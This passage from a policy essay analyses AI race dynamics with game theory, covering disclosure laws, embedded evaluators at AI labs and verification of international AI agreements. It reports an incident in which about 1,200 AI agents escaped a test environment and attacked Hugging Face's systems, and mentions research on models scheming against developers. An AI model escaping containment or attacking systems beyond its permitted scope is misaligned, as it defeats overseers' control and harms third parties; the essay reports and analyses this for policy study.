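3. How late do they learn it? News that reaches a rival after it has committed can't change its choice.
4. Does everyone know that everyone knows?

Public notice and confidential filing differ on the last question. Suppose that in the two-standards game, A must declare which standard it has built into its products. If A posts the declaration on a public register, B can read it, A knows that B can read it, and so on. The two developers are then close to common belief that B has seen the move, and A gets its 4 points.

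If A files the declaration confidentially, the regulator knows A's move but B has to guess it. B may also wonder whether A expects the filing to leak. If B is confident that A puts the chance of a leak above one half, B adopts standard A, just as B1 did in the infection argument. A can therefore gain the first-mover advantage even if the regulator never shows the filing to anyone. This conclusion and the later claims about who gains from disclosure are applications of Penta and Zuazo-Garin's argument, not findings about any real law.

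### The rules as of December 2026

The notification duty in the EU AI Act comes closest to a report of a first move. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model passes that threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so the notice can be due while the model is still training. Rivals don't receive the notice. The Commission must publish a list of these models, but the Act sets no deadline for adding a model and protects trade secrets.

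Such a notice also reveals little about the size of a project. In the data-centre game, B needs to know whether A is building a huge facility or a moderate one, but the notice is the same for both if either would let A train models past the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, adds that developers can arrange their training to stay below a threshold, and that better algorithms make the threshold less effective. Further training after the main run can also change what a model can do while using little computing power. She considers compute a useful screen because developers know it in advance, but not a definition of risk.

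California's SB 53 requires some disclosures to the public and others to the state. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, since January 2026 developers above the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations have had to publish reports on their models' release dates, intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Rivals can read these documents, but the model reports cover models that rivals could soon try themselves.

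Every three months, the same large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, which is the stage a rival would most like to know about. Because the filings follow a regular schedule, a rival who learns that a company has filed can't infer a change of plan. All frontier developers must also notify the office of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

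New York's RAISE Act similarly combines published safety plans with incident reports to the state, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

Rivals can learn the least from the federal arrangement. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for reviewing models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days. De Mooy wrote in August that participation was voluntary, that nobody had published the criteria, and that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. The administration had also reportedly told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. Outsiders occasionally see a side effect, such as OpenAI's two-week restricted rollout of GPT-5.6, but they can't tell which models are under review or would qualify for it.

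| Rule | What it reveals | To whom | How late | Do rivals share the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | That a model passes 10²⁵ operations | The Commission, then a public list | Two weeks for the notice, no deadline for the list | Only once the model is on the list |
| SB 53 public reports | Uses and limits of models, and large developers' risk plans | Everyone | Around release for models | Yes |
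| SB 53 risk summaries | Catastrophic risks from internal use | California | Up to three months | No |
| SB 53 incident notices | Critical safety incidents | California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety plans and incidents | Everyone for plans, New York for incidents | 72 hours for incidents | For plans only |
| Executive Order 14409 | Abilities of unreleased models | Federal government | At most 30 days before release | No |

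None of these rules requires a developer to report a decision to halt. Only the EU notice can reveal a large project near its start, and it goes first to a regulator.

Regulators may not learn everything they want to know either. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), he accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, a claim no court has yet tested.

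### Models the public has not seen

A report released with a model doesn't cover a more advanced model still inside the company. The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face involved such a model. About 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, roughly 95 percent of the agents ran an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

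The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI suspended access after the model failed in ways existing tests had not caught. Other companies have unreleased models too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

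A risk report can soon be out of date. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It therefore didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

These cases show that a gap exists but not how wide it is. None of them compares a company's best internal model with the best public one on the same tests, and a research model may be stronger in some ways and less finished in others. The gap creates a detection lag for rivals. If B judges A by what A has released, B is responding to where A stood an unknown number of months ago.

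AI companies also often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to the Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, calls for placing outside evaluators inside the companies. It argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

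### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. He compared them to the federal supervisors stationed in large banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day.

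The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

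Anthropic's later agreement with METR gives the evaluator more independence. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

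OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce, a nonprofit lab, will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

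Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms that fall well short of an employee's access:

- The pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests it refused.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.
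- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

The evaluators will learn more about unreleased models than anyone will learn through most of the reporting rules. Little of what they learn will help a rival judge the race, because none of the four is assigned to report how fast OpenAI is moving or whether it has stopped. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models also keeps rivals from seeing more of what OpenAI has.

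Delay is a smaller problem, at least for now. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the report. In the earlier pacing example, an agreement could survive a much longer detection lag, of about two years and eight months. But if everything in that example happened ten times faster, the limit would be just over three months, and a ten-week review would take up most of that time.

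If A announces that it has halted, B can dismiss the announcement as talk. B has more reason to believe an outside evaluator that sometimes disagrees with its host, as METR (2026) did when it concluded that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. But the evaluator must be able to find out whether A has halted. METR and a researcher from another nonprofit had only six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

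The OpenAI pilots led to a dispute within weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote in early December that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and had reduced the scope to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that this was only the initial access, that Meinke had misrepresented it, and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. The safety group Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

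### Who may talk to the evaluators

A company's staff may well know that it has quietly changed course even if documents and test results don't show it. Evaluators' access to staff therefore matters more for the race than it might seem, and the angriest dispute so far has been over this access.

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*). Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing intellectual property. OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns.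 It said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it remained committed to outside evaluators (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI has not published the evidence. Either way, other employees who aren't sure which conversations are safe may avoid all of them.

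OpenAI's November agreements limit these conversations. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, also objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

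Apollo's terms, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes, also bar it from publishing information based on staff discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Readers might learn something from that, but they couldn't safely treat each refusal as an admission, because a company can have ordinary commercial reasons to refuse.

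### The effect on each kind of race

In Chicken, public notice helps whoever commits first. With the earlier payoffs, if neither side sees the other's move and each chooses at random in equilibrium, there is a one-in-four chance that both race, and each expects 2 points. If A must publish an irreversible decision to race before B chooses, A gets 4, B gets 1 and they never both race. But each developer then has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it knows how dangerous its project is. Publishing a pause would hurt A, because B would respond by racing.

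Confidential filings could make Chicken more dangerous. As in the earlier example of two-sided doubt, both developers race if each thinks there is more than a one in four chance that its own filing will reach a rival that can still respond. They then collide if neither filing leaks. If everyone knows that the law covers only one developer, the doubt can become one-sided, so that developer might gain from having to report when its rival does not.

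Disclosure is most useful in a stag hunt, where both developers prefer a joint pause. A is willing to pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to see the pause in time, even if it expects B to race otherwise. A law could reveal pauses without mentioning them. If developers had to record the start of every large run on a public register immediately, a developer's absence from the register would reveal a pause. The EU list could reveal pauses this way only if the Commission updated it promptly and the threshold covered every project that mattered.

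In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, disclosure changes nothing, because both sides race regardless of what it reveals. It can help only if the game is repeated and they can respond to each other's past choices.

Openness can speed up a race, as it does in the data-centre game. A rule requiring developers to publish the size of every project would encourage A to build the huge facility, which it would not have built in secret.

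### Objections to disclosure

Companies object that outsiders could expose trade secrets. The concern is serious, because the information needed to judge a model's risks can be the same information rivals would pay for. Much of what would help in a stag hunt, such as the news that A has stopped, is less sensitive. De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent. The US government published thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, but kept its methods of assessment classified. Exact figures for computing power are harder to justify publishing, since a rival could use them to work out what it would cost to match a new ability. Reporting computing power in broad bands would reveal less, but it would also hide changes of pace within a band.

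A second objection is that a visible lead may spur rivals to cut corners, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. One response is to disclose halts immediately but report progress only in rough terms or after a delay. That would suit a stag hunt, but in Chicken it would expose the developer that gives way while protecting the one that races. A delay long enough to hide a small lead might also hide a broken agreement.

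Antitrust law limits what developers can do with the information. Under the US Sherman Act, courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal *per se*, so companies are unlikely to be able to justify them. Courts judge other agreements by a *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, whatever its motive. Courts would view a joint investment in safety research very differently if each company still set its own timetable.

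A company that admits evaluators on its own needs no agreement with a competitor, so the risk is low. The risk grows if two companies bargain over openness. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model would benefit from offering to be open only if its rival is too. If the aim of such an offer is to slow both firms down, it begins to resemble the agreement that Holland & Knight warns about. Amodei has acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A law requiring disclosure from both companies would remove the need to bargain over openness, but it wouldn't by itself protect an agreement on how fast to go.

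## Verification between states and the detection of hidden projects

A state can learn about a rival's AI project by spying on it, by inspecting it under an agreement, or by watching what the rival does to reassure others. Country B might learn the same fact about country A in any of these ways, but A's beliefs about what B knows would depend on the method. Penta and Zuazo-Garin's theorem is about such beliefs, though applying it to treaties and spies is an inference.

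Suppose B's intelligence service finds out that A has started a large training run, and A can't tell whether B knows. This closely matches the theorem's setting. If both states spy, neither can tell whether the other has seen its moves.

In Chicken, a state races if it expects its rival to see its move, so B would rather A underestimated B's spies. In the stag hunt, a state that expects to be seen pauses, which suits both sides, so B would like to prove that it can see A's move. But the proof might show A where the leak is, and A could close it. Secret intelligence is therefore hard to use for reassurance in the stag hunt, where reassurance would help most.

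With inspections, A doesn't have to guess what B knows about the projects A declares. If B's inspectors confirm a declared run, both states know about it, each knows that the other knows, and so on. A must still guess what B knows about undeclared projects, because B's confidence that there are none may rest partly on its spies.

A can also show restraint publicly, without any agreement. Everyone sees the signal, but B may doubt what it implies about A's later behaviour.

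### What inspectors could establish

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts the methods by what they require of the inspected state. Some, such as satellite imaging, need little or no access. Others need the state's permission, or special rules about advanced chips.

Methods that need no access can show roughly how much a state is investing in computing and electricity. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods can't reliably show what the computers are doing. Checking that requires the inspected state's cooperation.

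Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

- A declared training run produced the model that the state says it did.
- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires.
- The known data centres are not doing undeclared work.
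- There are no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used to break the agreement.

One proposal describes six layers of verification. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance by itself, and several together would cover each other's weak points.

| Layer | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
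| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted chips repeat parts of the declared work, and sensors estimate the total | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Nearly ready, with unclear effectiveness |
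| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Nearly ready, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | States already do this, with unclear effectiveness |

The sensor layer depends on comparing the computing a site did with the computing it declared. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and its power use over 90 days suggests that they did as much work as 80,000 chips running constantly, but the declared projects account for only 60,000. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unexplained work comes to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. There may be an innocent explanation, but inspectors would know how much work it had to account for. A measurement error of 1 percent at this site would amount to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so accounting that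 precise could rule out an undeclared run above the threshold there during those 90 days, but not at a site inspectors didn't know existed.

Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that a state could train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. One scheme would combine special hardware in each data centre with a separate facility that both sides trust to analyse confidential data.

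Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the verification layers that use chips, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, so an agreement signed in the next year or two would depend heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. They leave open whether a limit on computing would make anyone safer, which even perfect verification of the limit wouldn't show.

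### How much an alarm proves

No two states have yet run such a regime, so there is no record of how often it would catch a hidden project. As an invented example of how the layers might combine, suppose each of the six independently has a 50 percent chance of detecting a hidden project in a given year, and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm when there is none. Suppose also that, before any alarm, B thinks there is a 2 percent chance that A has a hidden project.

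| When B acts | Chance of catching a hidden project | Chance of a false alarm | B's confidence after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one layer raises an alarm | 98% | 26% | 7% |
| At least two do | 89% | 3% | 36% |
| At least three do | 66% | 0.2% | 86% |

If B waits for stronger evidence, it makes fewer false accusations but misses more projects. The layers of verification might also fail together. For example, whistleblower programmes and interviews could both reveal nothing if everyone on a secret project is loyal.

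The second row shows a milder version of Bagwell's problem. If B trusts A, B has good reason to dismiss an alarm, so A has less reason to comply.

An inspection after each alarm could show whether a violation had occurred, but states have struggled to agree on how many inspections to allow. An August 2026 article in the defence outlet War on the Rocks recalls the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

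### Declaring a run in advance

War on the Rocks applies this history to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it began, and could carry it out only under monitoring. The regime would work roughly as follows:

1. National laws require AI developers, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.
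2. A jointly run secretariat receives limited reports on chip use and compares them with chip inventories and other evidence.
3. If the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat asks for controlled access to the site.
4. The two states have already agreed on what counts as a serious breach and what follows from one.

This bargain gives each side a warning without limiting how far either can advance. It makes sense if both expect to keep developing AI, neither thinks a small lead will become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency response to a surprise would outweigh the benefit of secrecy.

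A leader that expects a lasting monopoly would refuse. Let *C* be what the leader saves by avoiding surprises, *M* the value of the monopoly, and *h* the amount by which a warning to its rival lowers the leader's chance of getting it. Let *E* be the harm from secrets that monitoring exposes. The leader gains from signing only if

*C* > *hM* + *E*.

Suppose *C* is 5, *M* is 100 and *E* is 2. If a warning lowers the leader's chance of a monopoly by two percentage points, the right-hand side is 4 and the leader signs. If it lowers the chance by ten points, the right-hand side is 12 and the leader refuses. The laggard has no monopoly to lose, so it might sign in either case. It may infer from a refusal that the leader expects to gain a permanent lead, although fear of exposing secrets could explain the refusal just as well.

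*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States can keep its lead through strong export controls and cybersecurity.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that the security risk of being inspected, written here as *E*, helps explain why arms control is so rare. As War on the Rocks summarises their account, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later war. The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work share a building. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, while a fermenter might make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A training cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same chips might serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the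 armed forces.

Better technology may not remove the conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets. Software that can spot a forbidden run may also work out a laboratory's schedule from the data it submits. If a government limits the data to prevent this, domestic opponents can point to the remaining doubt and demand more intrusive inspections. War on the Rocks therefore calls for systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. It regards whether this could be done against a hostile state as conjecture. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing secrets. The more cautious view seems right for now, because states have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology.

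### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter a rival from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. But a state can't sabotage a project it hasn't detected. Another illustrative game shows how much a state might need to observe for this threat to work.

| | B tolerates the project | B sabotages it |
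|---|---|---|
| **A races for dominance** | 4, −4 | −1, −2 |
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, −3 |

Both states are better off when B can see A's choice. If A is certain that B will see it, A expects racing to bring sabotage and a payoff of −1, so it holds back, B leaves it alone, and both get 0. If A is certain that B won't see it, A does better by racing, whatever B does. B can work this out, so it attacks without evidence, and A gets −1 and B gets −2.

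Higher-order doubt can't replace observation here. As in Bagwell's game, the Stackelberg outcome isn't an equilibrium of the static game, because if B can't see A's move and A expects B to tolerate the project, A would rather race.

A is sure to hold back only if it thinks the chance of being seen is above 80 percent. Below 50 percent, it races. In between, its choice depends on what it expects B to do if B sees nothing. These cut-offs apply to A's estimate, so B could have excellent spies and still fail to deter A if A believes its project is secret.

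With these payoffs, B also has to be more than 60 percent sure that A is racing before it prefers sabotage. None of the rules in the earlier table of alarms meets both requirements. Acting on two alarms would catch 89 percent of projects, but B would be only 36 percent sure that it had found one. Waiting for three would make B 86 percent sure, but it would catch only 66 percent of projects. The results depend on the figures chosen, but a government that relies on sabotage for deterrence needs to detect most hidden projects and rarely suspect an innocent rival.

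### Signals of restraint

The leader can also try to make its rival less afraid of losing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. This kind of restraint is meant to make a preventive attack less likely, and it doesn't require the United States to slow down.

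One method is *tying hands*, in which a government makes a promise that it would suffer for breaking. A president might stake the nation's reputation on a public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. A lasting advantage in AI might be worth far more than a good reputation, so even an aggressive government could make the promise and break it once it had the advantage. A sincere government might also change its mind, or lose an election to people who never intended to keep the promise.

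A stronger method, called a *foreclosure guarantee*, is an action that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals in this way. This is closer to Stackelberg's irreversible commitment, but the mechanisms that might work best depend on technology that doesn't yet exist.

The promise doesn't have to be fully convincing. Suppose a rival values its survival at 100 and expects to lose 20 in a preventive war. It attacks if it believes there is more than a 20 percent chance that the United States would otherwise destroy it. If it is sure that the United States is about to gain overwhelming power, it holds back only if it thinks the chance of misuse is below 20 percent. If it sees only an even chance that such power is possible, and an even chance that the United States would get it if so, it holds back even if it thinks the chance of misuse is as high as 80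 percent. Patell and Guest make this point without numbers, arguing that restraint is much easier to demonstrate to a rival with realistic doubts.

Credible restraint could also make a joint pause easier by making losing less harmful. In the earlier stag hunt from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, with a 20 percent risk of disaster, a state that badly feared losing would pause only if it thought its rival was at least 62 percent likely to do the same. If losing did the state no harm, that threshold would fall to 29 percent.

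A government can promise restraint only for what it controls, and American companies, not the government, are closest to building powerful AI. Patell and Guest reply that rivals may not care about the distinction. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### The talks between the United States and China

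The United States and China have begun talking about AI, but the arrangements they have announced don't include declarations of training runs. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Trump met President Xi later that month, the two countries announced a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly the same except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

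Through the planned US-China AI incident channel, each side would learn about some accidents, but not about the other's plans. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would need domestic companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree which were serious enough to pass on. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next talks would also cover sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date of the next round as 27 November.

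Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this commitment. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported only that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments may therefore not share an understanding of what they agreed to, let alone of whether each is complying.

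The conditions for exchanging advance warnings also seem only partly met. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. A government that believes it is ahead and needs to stay there may expect to lose more than it gains from warning its rival.

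At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, several of China's advisers rejected calls from American AI executives to slow down, although they supported cooperation with the United States on safety. One of them, Gong Ke, suggested mandatory incident reports like those in aviation, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

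Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Because the AI dialogue began within the trade talks, a breakdown over tariffs could interrupt it.

### What a regime would have to make commonly known

A future agreement could strengthen or weaken the first mover's position without changing what either state can build. In a game of Chicken, a register showing which state committed first favours that state and gives both a reason to hurry. To avoid this, both could file their plans on the same day and open them together. Neither would then move first, but each would choose without seeing the other's choice, so both might race.

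A waiting period might work better. If a state declares a training run in January but can't begin until April, its rival can respond before the run starts, and either can withdraw. Because the declaration doesn't commit either state, neither gains much by declaring first. But as April approaches, each would want the other to withdraw, so the agreement would also have to settle what happens if neither does.

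How easily a state can reverse its choice also matters, and both sides need to know this. If an agreement lets inspectors suspend a large training run, starting one commits a state less firmly to racing, which reduces the leader's advantage. In a stag hunt, the agreement should also make halts hard to undo, for instance by placing chips in joint custody, so that a rival can rely on a halt it observes. In Chicken, a state that gave up its chips alone would be taking a risk, because its rival could then race safely, so both would need to hand over their chips at the same time.

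Each state also needs to know what the other can see. Inspecting only country A could give A the leader's advantage in Chicken, as one-sided leaks did earlier. Equal inspection rights prevent this, but unreliable inspections can make both states race, each hoping that the other will see it and give way. With the earlier payoffs, a one in three chance of being seen is enough to cause this, but an agreed one in ten chance is not. In a stag hunt, more inspection does not cause this harm.

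Governments could publish how often inspectors visit and what their instruments record, but they are unlikely to publish how often their spies succeed. Even a well-designed treaty would therefore leave each side guessing about part of what the other knows.
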